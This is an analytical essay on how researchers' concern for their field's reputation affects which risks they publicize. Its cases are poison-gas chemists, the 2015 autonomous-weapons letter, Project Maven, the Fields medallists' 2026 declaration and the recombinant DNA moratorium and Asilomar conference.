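# How Concern for Their Field's Reputation Shapes the Risks AI Researchers Publicize

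## What a field's reputation is and why researchers protect it

Scientists in the same field share its reputation. When outsiders think well of genetics or artificial intelligence, everyone who works in the field benefits, and when one laboratory causes a scandal, colleagues who had nothing to do with it tend to suffer too. Researchers therefore have a reason to care which dangers of their work the public hears about that is separate from concern for the people those dangers might hurt. This field-protective motive is the wish to protect a research field's public image, funding or freedom.

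Concern for a field's reputation can lead researchers to publicize a risk or to play it down. After the First World War, American opinion turned against poison gas and the chemists who had developed it. The chemists replied that gas was the "most humane" of weapons because it supposedly kept casualties down, and that their research would have peacetime benefits and deserved public support. The American Chemical Society lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol, the treaty that banned chemical weapons, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2025). In 2015, AI researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons and gave protecting their field's reputation as one of their reasons. These cases leave open why the same motive leads to a warning in one case and reassurance in another, and whether either response makes the people at risk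 safer.

### Collective reputation

A collective reputation is the standing that outsiders give to a whole group because they cannot judge each member separately. The economist Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, built what was, to his knowledge, the first formal model of it. In the model, an employer meets a worker and assigns either a valuable task that goes badly wrong if the worker cheats or a less valuable one where cheating matters less. Some workers never cheat and some always do. The model's results depend mainly on a third group, the opportunists, who weigh the quick gain from cheating against the later harm from a bad record. Employers see those records imperfectly, so a worker who has cheated may still look clean. A clean record is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the employer has to consider how honest such workers generally are.

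Trust and distrust can each sustain themselves under these rules. In a trusted group, a clean record earns the valuable task, so opportunists keep their records clean and the group deserves its trust. In a distrusted group, even a worker with a clean record gets the dull task, so opportunists gain little from honesty and cheat. Tirole also modeled a trusted group that goes through a single short period when cheating brings larger gains. The workers who cheat then have spoiled records and keep cheating afterward. Outsiders cannot tell newcomers from these workers, so they suspect both. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers also find that honesty is not worth the trouble. In the published version of *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) wrote that new members "may suffer from an original sin of their elders" long after the elders have gone.

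Tirole developed his model with bribery and car factories in mind, and it needs two adjustments to fit scientists. First, it treats a group's reputation as an average of members' past conduct, so one crook among ten thousand would hardly matter, but real scandals do far more damage. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, point to a psychological reason: vivid events have an outsized effect on how outsiders see a group. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* goes further and treats industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, whose level depends on the worst contributor. Second, Tirole's outsiders deal with members one at a time, while a legislature or a funding agency often punishes everyone at once.

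The management researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons", which, like a common pasture, all of them depend on and any one can spoil. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) gathered the evidence. When one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that recalled them. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear industry's safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Regulators can also formally hold a whole industry responsible. The US government could not work out which firms had filled the country's toxic dumps, so it charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

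Outsiders can be fair when they do this. Firms in one industry use similar methods, as do laboratories in one field, so an accident at one is some evidence about the rest, and a field's reputation can fall because the public has learned something true.

### What a good name buys

None of these authors studied research fields, so extending their findings from firms to scientists is an inference, but the history of gain-of-function research fits it fairly well. These experiments give an organism new or stronger traits, here ones that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories accidentally exposed staff to anthrax, shipped out samples contaminated with H5N1 bird flu, and found smallpox in a cardboard box in a refrigerator. None of these incidents involved a genetically altered pathogen, but that autumn the government paused its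 funding of gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. Virologists who had no part in the incidents lost grants.

A field also depends on its reputation to attract recruits and to stay free from outside control. Yue and Ingram give the example of the hotel trade, whose image rose when Cornell University founded a school of hotel administration and so presented hotel-keeping as a profession for talented people. To avoid outside control, professions often regulate themselves, writing their own rules and applying them to their own members. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar and drew up principles for their own genetic experiments, and critics have accused them of trying to avoid government oversight this way.

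Finally, a good reputation brings deference, meaning that the public leaves technical disputes to the experts. Before Covid-19, scientists and officials argued over gain-of-function research in journals and committees, and most citizens had never heard of it. By early 2025, a new administration was preparing a ban, and the virologists who had defended the research were sidelined. The New Atlantis blames them for keeping the debate among insiders, though it grants that partisan politics also played a part.

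### Motives that look alike

Several other motives can produce the same public statement. One is personal ambition, which can even conflict with the field's interest. The New Atlantis history reports private complaints from some virologists that prestigious journals may favour experiments on real biological material over computer simulations, and that riskier work is more likely to be published. The individual researcher then gets the publication, while every colleague shares the consequences of an accident.

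An employer's commercial interest also differs from concern for the field's reputation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three incentives for a company to do safety research: a reputation that attracts staff and customers, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. A company gains by looking safer than its competitors, so its employees might welcome a warning that embarrasses a rival, while someone protecting the whole field's reputation would regret it.

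Sincere optimism is probably the hardest motive to distinguish from a wish to protect the field. Researchers who think a danger is remote will say so whether or not anyone's grant depends on it, and people who expect a technology to do good are the most likely to go into it. So we would expect a field to be full of reassuring experts even if none of them ever thought about its reputation.

Finally, concern for the public can prompt the same warning as concern for the field's reputation. The two motives lead to different choices only when people could get hurt without the field being blamed, or when a scare would hurt only the field. Most researchers presumably have several of these motives at once and could not say how much each one influences them.

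### The Fields medallists' declaration

A recent case shows how hard it is to say what counts as a concern about a field's reputation. On 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had drawn up within about a week. They wrote that AI companies harm mathematics and mathematicians by pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. They said famous problems have served as landmarks, since a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and turning into textbooks. In their view, solving problems is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight", and large numbers of machine-made answers could stop people from passing ideas on. The medallists also complained of rushed announcements and missing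 credit.

The medallists are defending their field, but this is only partly field-protective in the sense used here, because they hardly mention public image or funding. They are defending the purpose of mathematics, which a person can care about whether or not outsiders are watching. Image and purpose do overlap, though. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), writing as co-author of an earlier declaration, objected that industry publicity promotes "a distorted image of the purposes and priorities of mathematics", which is a complaint about both.

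The 25 prizewinners' position could also be read less generously, as self-interest. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, observed that AI upsets a system of prizes and prestige for whoever solves a hard problem first. He did not accuse the prizewinners of protecting their own prestige, and he may have an interest of his own because he works for an AI developer. Self-interest is also a weaker explanation than it looks, because the medallists already have their medals and any loss of prestige would fall mostly on the people coming after them.

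*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) raised a more basic difficulty, which is that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand mathematics to those who seek understanding so that they can solve problems. Gowers did not want to tell either kind that their temperament was wrong. If that is right, the declaration protects one idea of the field against another, and the field has no single interest.

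The case is also unusual because the danger comes from somebody else's research. If the companies did everything the medallists want, mathematicians would give up little of their own work, whereas researchers who warn about their own field usually have more to lose.

### Separable and core risks

Some risks threaten a field's research more than others. A separable risk comes from one use of a technology, which governments could ban while most of the field's research continues. A core risk comes from the field's central research, so acting on it would restrict that research. For example, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would still allow AI for translation or medical scans, but a limit on how capable general AI systems may become would restrict the daily work of the leading laboratories.

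A testable prediction is that wanting to protect their field makes researchers more willing to warn about separable risks and less willing to warn about core risks. Researchers can condemn an abuse and keep both their good name and their research, but the remedy for a core risk would require giving up the research.

The chemists of the 1920s don't easily fit this expectation. Poison gas looks separable, since a ban would have left dyes, drugs and fertilisers alone, yet the chemists' professional society fought the treaty. War work may have become part of the profession's claim on public support, in which case gas was not separable for them. But if risks can be relabelled after the event whenever they don't fit, no evidence can count against the theory. Each risk therefore has to be classified by how much research a restriction would stop, before anyone looks at what the researchers said.

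Sincere optimism could also explain even a perfect match. People who believe in their field's central project will be calm about it and angry at those who abuse it, even if they never think about the field's reputation. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about researchers' motives.

### Four kinds of evidence for a motive

**Stated reasons** are the simplest kind. The AI researchers who wrote that autonomous weapons would tarnish their field openly stated a concern for its reputation. But people choose reasons to suit an audience, and may omit one that sounds selfish or add one because it will move their colleagues. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) compares the medallists' claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care" with the profession's record. For example, Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize,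 was told when looking for jobs that "people did not hire women". This record undermines the claim about the community, but it is much weaker evidence about the 25 signatories, who may sincerely want mathematics to live up to the description.

**Differences between private and public statements** can be stronger evidence. If a researcher calls a danger serious in emails to colleagues but negligible in testimony to legislators, the difference needs explaining. But people also think aloud in private, change their minds within days, and slant what they tell their friends. Released documents are also a skewed sample, since whoever was suing or investigating often chose them.

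When a warning or a reassurance appears just as a field comes under threat, the timing is some evidence that the researchers are protecting their field, but it is limited because an accident or a breakthrough nearly always brings new information along with the threat. The medallists' declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, noted that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before. Tao said the situation had got markedly worse, with companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems whatever their value to society. The dates are consistent with both wounded professional pride and a change of mind on new evidence.

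The remaining kind is a **warning against interest**, which can be expected to harm the person or field that gives it and deserves more trust for that reason. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the pace of AI development and its implications for humanity. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) raises the suspicion that such talk is company hype, and the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* (2026) states that none of its signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the industry. The signatories were therefore not serving an employer's interest, but the letter could still serve their field's, because other leading mathematicians had protested five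 days earlier at what the same companies were doing to mathematics, and a slower AI industry would ease that problem as well.

An individual researcher's interests can be just as mixed. Gowers disclosed that he had early access to OpenAI's models and free use of its paid ones, but had never received payment. He added that AI's success had removed a main motivation for his own research group's work. Interests also depend on the time frame, since a voluntary pause that hurts a field this year may spare it a stricter law the next. A researcher with a stake in the matter can still be right, so the useful question is how far to discount the testimony, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

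### Four fields

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In a 1974 letter, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in experiments with it before anyone had been harmed, and biologists complied.

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, which would build products by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. He also warned about machines that copy themselves. Many working nanotechnologists did not want to be associated with either idea.

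Two papers published in 2012 made gain-of-function research publicly controversial by showing that genetically altered H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets through the air. Critics fear that such research could cause a pandemic, though its defenders consider it necessary to prepare for one.

AI researchers have campaigned against some uses of their technology and disagreed bitterly over whether the technology itself endangers humanity. Many leading researchers work for companies that sell it, so it is unusually hard to tell the field's interests from their employers'.

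## How protecting the field's name led AI researchers to oppose autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter against autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, helped organize it. In *Open letter on AI weapons*, the institute's founder, Tegmark (2015), counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people who had signed early on. The early signatories included 14 current and past presidents of the field's professional bodies.

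The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans choose their targets. The signatories thought such weapons were feasible within years and mainly feared an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

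Before calling for a ban, the signatories also wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building autonomous weapons and "do not want others to tarnish their field by doing so". They feared a public backlash that would deprive society of some of AI's future benefits. They openly gave protecting their field as a reason, though they presented the field's loss as everyone's loss. It is unclear how much this reason influenced the researchers. The 11,000 signatories from outside the field had no field to protect, so the arms-race argument was presumably enough for them, and it may have been enough for most of the researchers too.

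### The reputational argument step by step

The reputational argument needs four premises:

1. Autonomous weapons will revolt the public.
2. The revulsion will spread from the weapons to the rest of AI.
3. A ban would prevent this.
4. A ban would cost most AI researchers nothing.

Public revulsion is likely if an autonomous weapon massacres civilians on camera, but otherwise it is far from certain. Americans turned against poison gas after the First World War, yet few had objected when their own army used it in 1918. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argued that replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier to win domestic support for a war of aggression, because fewer of the attacker's own people die. Having fewer humans on the battlefield also means fewer witnesses. AI researchers may be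 poor judges of how the public would react. A 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues) found that researchers had little trust in their countries' militaries to develop AI in the public interest, whereas an earlier survey had found that Americans rated the US military among the most trustworthy actors.

Tirole's model gives a reason to expect revulsion at autonomous weapons to spread to the rest of AI, since outsiders who cannot tell researchers apart will judge them together. One critic who declined to sign, writing in The Conversation, argued that if military work tarnishes a field, AI "was born tarnished", because Alan Turing did his wartime computing for British signals intelligence. The critic added that the internet also had military beginnings, and that nobody thinks less of Daniel Kahneman's psychology because the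 Israeli military partly funded it. These examples suggest that people forgive military origins when the civilian results are useful. But breaking codes is very different from building a machine that picks out people and kills them, and I doubt the public would treat the two alike.

Poison gas is a closer comparison, but the evidence from it is mixed. The New Atlantis quotes an editorial in *The Nation* that blamed the profession as a whole, accusing "our chemists" of handing ever deadlier gases to governments, "apparently with a clear conscience". But American science had more public recognition after the war than before it, and people still wanted the dyes and drugs that chemists made.

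The proposed ban would also have covered only offensive weapons, as the critic in The Conversation pointed out. He suspected the campaigners had calculated that NATO, Israel, Japan and others would never give up automated defences such as the Patriot missile system, on which they had spent billions. Exempting these systems was sensible diplomacy, but one that shot down an airliner would probably disgrace AI just as badly as an offensive weapon would. The exemption makes more sense if the signatories mainly wanted a ban that could slow an arms race.

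Whether a ban would affect most researchers depends on how governments enforce it. A ban on deploying the weapons would leave most research alone. A government could try to stop the weapons earlier by controlling chips or code, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that much of the software comes from work on self-driving cars and warehouse robots, and that the hardware is ordinary. Their example is the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, whose onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second. American export controls on chips started at 4,800 trillion. Controls strict enough to cover the V-Bat's computer would also cover much civilian robotics.

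### A cheap warning

The letter is consistent with a field-protective motive because its signatories had little to give up. They did not want to build these weapons anyway, and the people who would have to stop were arms manufacturers, armies and a minority of colleagues. The signatories were therefore not warning against their own interests, which fits the prediction that researchers will speak up most readily about separable risks.

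In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. They asked each respondent about two of three military uses of AI. Of those asked about each use, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20 percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. All three uses can be separated from the rest of AI research, which may make them easier to object to but doesn't explain why researchers object to one and tolerate another. How close the work comes to killing people explains that better. Moral concern and fear of disgrace could each produce this result, so the survey can't be used to distinguish between them.

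Thirty-one percent of respondents also said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. These are only statements of intent, and the sample overrepresented academics, who were less likely to face the choice.

A more serious objection is that staying out of weapons work to protect the field's name may not help the people at risk. The critic in The Conversation wanted AI researchers to work on military robots because they are best placed to establish whether a machine can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. If careful researchers stay away, armies can hire less careful ones. But careful researchers who take part could also bring the weapons sooner and make them respectable. I don't think there is a general answer to whether taking part helps, but someone who cares only about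 the field's name doesn't need to ask, because abstaining is enough to protect it.

As a middle course, researchers could take part in the diplomacy without building anything. Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, noted that the UN talks on autonomous weapons were unusually open to outside observers, but that few scientists attended except those invited to speak. Vignard warned that letters sent from afar "risk being dismissed as advocacy". Some prominent researchers did attend and address the meetings, which took far more time than signing a letter.

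### The chemists' precedent

The signatories of 2015 appealed to history, writing that chemists and biologists have "broadly supported" the agreements that prohibit chemical and biological weapons. But American chemists in the 1920s broadly opposed such a ban.

The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war. That August, the American Chemical Society met in Los Angeles, where, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925), over a thousand members adopted resolutions calling the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. The members argued that the ban meant giving up humane methods for "the old butchery", and that ratifying the protocol would hamper scientific research for national defence. The society then lobbied senators, and in December 1926 the government withdrew the treaty from the Senate without a vote.

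The society held this position for 45 years. Alan Nixon (1973), then its president, told the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a 1970 resolution had replaced the one from 1925 and reversed the society's "long-standing opposition". By then President Richard Nixon had already asked the Senate to ratify, so the chemists were following their government. But in 1973 they went further than the president and backed ratification without his proviso that tear gas and herbicides remained legal. The United States ratified in 1975.

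The comparison in the 2015 letter therefore holds for the chemists' later views, but not for what the largest American society did when the treaty was new. It is harder to say how far the society was acting to protect its field. Its resolutions gave research as a reason, and at least 500 of its members had served in the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was fighting for its survival. But the chemists may also have believed what they said. According to British army figures, widely cited then and disputed since, only about 3 percent of gas casualties died. The lobbying was also not the only reason the treaty failed. President Coolidge's administration let about eighteen months pass before the Senate debate and failed to enlist the army and navy in support.

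My best guess is that the two fields took opposite sides because of timing. The chemists had already built their weapon and won recognition for it, so a ban would have condemned their past work and threatened their future funding. Most AI researchers in 2015 had not built autonomous weapons, so they could protect their field's name by opposing them. If this is right, AI researchers' support for a ban should weaken as more of them do military work.

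### Project Maven and what made protests work

In March 2018, the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October, it dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud-computing contract.

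The employees objected on moral grounds to what they called the business of war, but they also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. This resembles the reputational argument of 2015, except that it concerns the company's reputation instead of the field's. Managers probably found this version more persuasive, since they are responsible for their own company's reputation and can do little about that of AI in general.

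Belfield attributed the success of such campaigns to a strong shared culture and the bargaining power of scarce workers. AI researchers could act together because they attended the same conferences and broadly agreed about their responsibilities. They were also hard to replace. Even specialists with little industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year, and a company that lost them could not keep operating with only a few staff. Google was more vulnerable to bad publicity than a firm like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients, because Google depends on the public using its services. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers.

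A boycott of a South Korean institute worked in a similar way, by withholding collaboration that the institute needed. In April 2018, 50 researchers pledged not to collaborate with any part of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The institute soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

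Belfield chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often protests fail. Employees also protested contracts with American immigration and border agencies, but had not clearly succeeded by the time Belfield wrote. Belfield expected the researchers' power to depend on whether the supply of trained people caught up with demand and whether a larger, more varied workforce still agreed about military work.

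The two conditions help explain why researchers could sway Google within three months but not the major military powers. A state that wants autonomous weapons can turn to defence contractors whose engineers never signed anything. Google's withdrawal from Maven kept its own staff out of the programme, but the work continued, and Palantir became the main software supplier.

### From the field's name to its freedom

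By 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought the time for discussing a full ban was passing, because the major powers had already committed themselves to autonomous weapons. They proposed more modest limits, such as keeping human troops alongside the machines and publishing detailed reports on how armies use them. They warned AI researchers that a backlash might still bring heavy regulation of AI in general, but they were at least as worried about how governments that value the weapons would treat research. Once AI is central to national defence, a state has reasons to censor publications, restrict foreign researchers and steer grants towards military topics. The United States had already barred some Chinese researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also cited the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who later founded China's rocket programme.

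They wanted limits on the weapons but opposed limits on basic AI research, including restrictions that several leading machine-learning researchers had recently called for, as the distinction between separable and core risks would lead us to expect. But they also have an independent argument against limiting research, which is that the code and expertise have already spread worldwide, so restricting them would hurt science and barely slow the weapons. If they are right, someone with no stake in the field should oppose the restrictions too.

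The campaign against autonomous weapons was meant to protect AI research from government controls, but it could also help bring them about. If people keep comparing AI weapons to nuclear weapons, governments may start to treat AI researchers as they once treated nuclear scientists, restricting their travel and blocking their publications.

### Military AI in 2026

No treaty has followed the 2015 letter. Governments had already agreed in 2013 to take up the subject, so the letter did not put it on the agenda. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). But the main talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026)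 reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the members' November conference in Geneva. The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Tegmark complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year.

AI companies, meanwhile, have moved closer to the military. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in early 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic also sold its Claude models to the Pentagon. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement, while the Pentagon demanded that it allow every lawful use. The dispute ended a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

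The courts have since disagreed about the label. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked the wider measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September a federal appeals court upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic's second limit is close to what the signatories of 2015 wanted. Keeping to it was much more expensive than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of conviction, although a company can also hope that a principled stand will attract staff and customers. Tegmark concluded in February 2026 that people's safety and rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

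The predicted backlash against the field depended on autonomous weapons coming into use, which has only partly happened. ABC News reported activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. So far it is hard to name a civilian AI project that has lost funding or freedom because weapons disgusted the public. The restrictions on Chinese researchers came from rivalry between governments. People also distrust AI for many reasons unrelated to war, so even a clear fall in the field's standing would be difficult to attribute to weapons.

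The clearest penalty came from a government and fell on Anthropic, which had refused some military uses. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the result as exclusion from military contracts. Researchers who want to protect their funding now have a reason to keep quiet about autonomous weapons. That reason hardly applied to the signatories of 2015, and it makes the researchers' position more like that of the chemists in 1925.

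## How biologists chose which recombinant DNA risks to discuss

Unlike the AI researchers who signed the 2015 letter, most of whom had no wish to build the weapons they warned about, biologists in the early 1970s warned about experiments they badly wanted to do, and then put some of them off for seven months. But when they met in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume, they discussed laboratory accidents and kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda.

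### A phone call about somebody else's experiment

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry foreign genes into cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz also planned to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer among people, and telephoned Berg to object.

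Berg was annoyed and argued back, but most of the colleagues he consulted shared the worry. They thought the chance of harm was small but couldn't say it was zero, and by the autumn Berg had postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) quotes Pollack calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson was close to these events, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

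In an interview reproduced in Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Pollack explained why he had been the one to object. He saw the new techniques up close but did not need them, so he could worry about them "without threatening my own career". He said he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had been using them, adding that "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work".

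In the years that followed, Berg also noticed that scientists readily admitted that other people's experiments were risky but not that their own were, which he called self-serving. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, remarked that everyone treated their own system as safe but saw no reason to assume that a neighbour's was.

A more innocent explanation is that people know their own experiments best, and most of these experiments were in fact safe. But Grace points out that if the disagreement were only about information, well-informed experts should have been able to settle it quickly by talking. Pollack's admission also counts against this explanation, because he was describing himself. Not everyone showed the bias, however. Mertz thought the danger was extremely remote and still gave up what had looked like a very good thesis project.

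This bias may have made it easier to agree on collective rules, since most people will find a restriction reasonable if it applies to somebody else. It also meant that the people who knew most about an experiment were the least likely to call it dangerous.

### Going public

In June 1973, at an informal research meeting called a Gordon Conference, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco described how an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut this way will join, whatever organisms they came from. Berg's earlier method had required a lot of skill and a series of enzymes that were difficult to work with, but with EcoRI almost any laboratory could combine almost any DNA.

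Two of the researchers present asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The participants voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. A smaller majority voted to publish the request in the journal *Science*, so some participants were willing to raise the risk with the Academy but not publicly.

Concern for the field's standing was a reason both to keep quiet about risks and to discuss them. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference, reports that Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would "disturb the public unnecessarily" and lead to harmful restrictions on all research. Fredrickson found a similar worry in the Academy's archives. Paul Marks, chair of its medical division, wrote in August 1973 that he was as concerned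 about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards themselves. Others thought silence would do more damage if the public later decided that scientists had been irresponsible.

The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, eleven scientists in all, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, now usually called the Berg letter. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

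- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins that they did not already make
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, or to other viral DNA

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) was less strict about experiments that joined animal DNA to plasmids or bacterial viruses, asking researchers only to weigh the risks carefully. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

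David Baltimore, one of the signatories, later said they gave a weaker warning about animal DNA because the arguments against it were vaguer and more convoluted, and the committee would have had much more trouble getting the statement accepted if it had pressed them. So the signatories based the warning partly on what their colleagues would accept. They also had their own work at stake. The letter's references show that four of the eleven (Stanley Cohen, Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis) had already been splicing toad or fruit-fly DNA. This fits the prediction that researchers will give up peripheral work more readily than their main work. But weaker evidence would justify weaker advice even if none of them had worked with animal DNA.

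The Academy's president, Philip Handler, cared how the letter would look and was determined that it not seem like a private message from a few scientists to their colleagues. Fredrickson's comparison of the drafts suggests that the Academy's reviewers replaced an impression of self-sacrifice with a call for all scientists to join in. If this was image management, it broadened the warning without softening it.

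### How much the pause cost

Many scientists protested the moratorium, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Baltimore, for example, set aside polio studies that relied on the new technique.

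Some Europeans suspected that the Americans were giving up less under the moratorium than it seemed. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a 1975 interview with Charles Weissmann, who directed an institute of molecular biology in Zürich. Somebody had told Weissmann that the Americans were running "a closed shop". They supposedly already had some very interesting first results and would probably keep exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Weissmann repeated this as a rumor and did not vouch for it.

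The suspicion that the Americans wanted the pause so they could pull further ahead doesn't hold up very well. If they observed the pause too, they could not have used it that way, and Berg was keen to have Europeans help write the rules that would end it. He told Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, that non-Americans had to be involved in producing the recommendations, and Brenner joined the organizing committee. The Europeans did have a point that the moratorium required a real sacrifice, but the sacrifice was shared. A laboratory that stops alone may lose a discovery to its rivals, while one that stops along with everyone else loses only time. The scientists who called for the moratorium also expected it to end once the international meeting had dealt with the hazards.

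### Lawmakers and lawyers

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Many thought they had to agree on something or lose control of the matter. Brenner warned repeatedly that doing nothing would look self-serving and bring government interference or even legislation. Berg later said that the threat of badly designed regulation was "some motivation" for the scientists to write recommendations themselves. Boyer, who hated the conference, thought the attempt to forestall the government was self-serving.

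The biologists did not object to all oversight, but they cared about who would write the regulations. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes a broad consensus, formed in 1972 and 1973, that the public would keep its confidence in the research only if scientists accepted some explicit government regulation of their laboratories.

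On the third evening a panel of lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence, strict liability and workers' compensation to the scientists, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have the final say over safety in their laboratories. This was elementary law, but Dworkin recalled that the scientists found it "novel, shocking and frightening". Berg thought the session changed the outcome of the meeting, because people who had wanted to carry on as before now accepted that they could not leave without making recommendations. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer was disturbed that his colleagues seemed to be worrying about the damages they might have to pay rather than the risk that somebody might get cancer.

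Fear of a lawsuit differs from a wish to protect the field, since it would sway even a researcher who didn't care about molecular biology. But the lawyers' talk also touched on the field's freedom. Richard Roblin, one of the organizers, observed that some scientists left willing to accept a little regulation if it came from the NIH, which funded their research and let researchers help write its rules, rather than from labour inspectors.

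Fears of legislation and liability help explain why a divided conference agreed on rules, but not how the warning began. Fredrickson notes that in 1972 the argument was still contained within molecular biology, so Pollack and Mertz were not responding to any public threat to recombinant DNA research.

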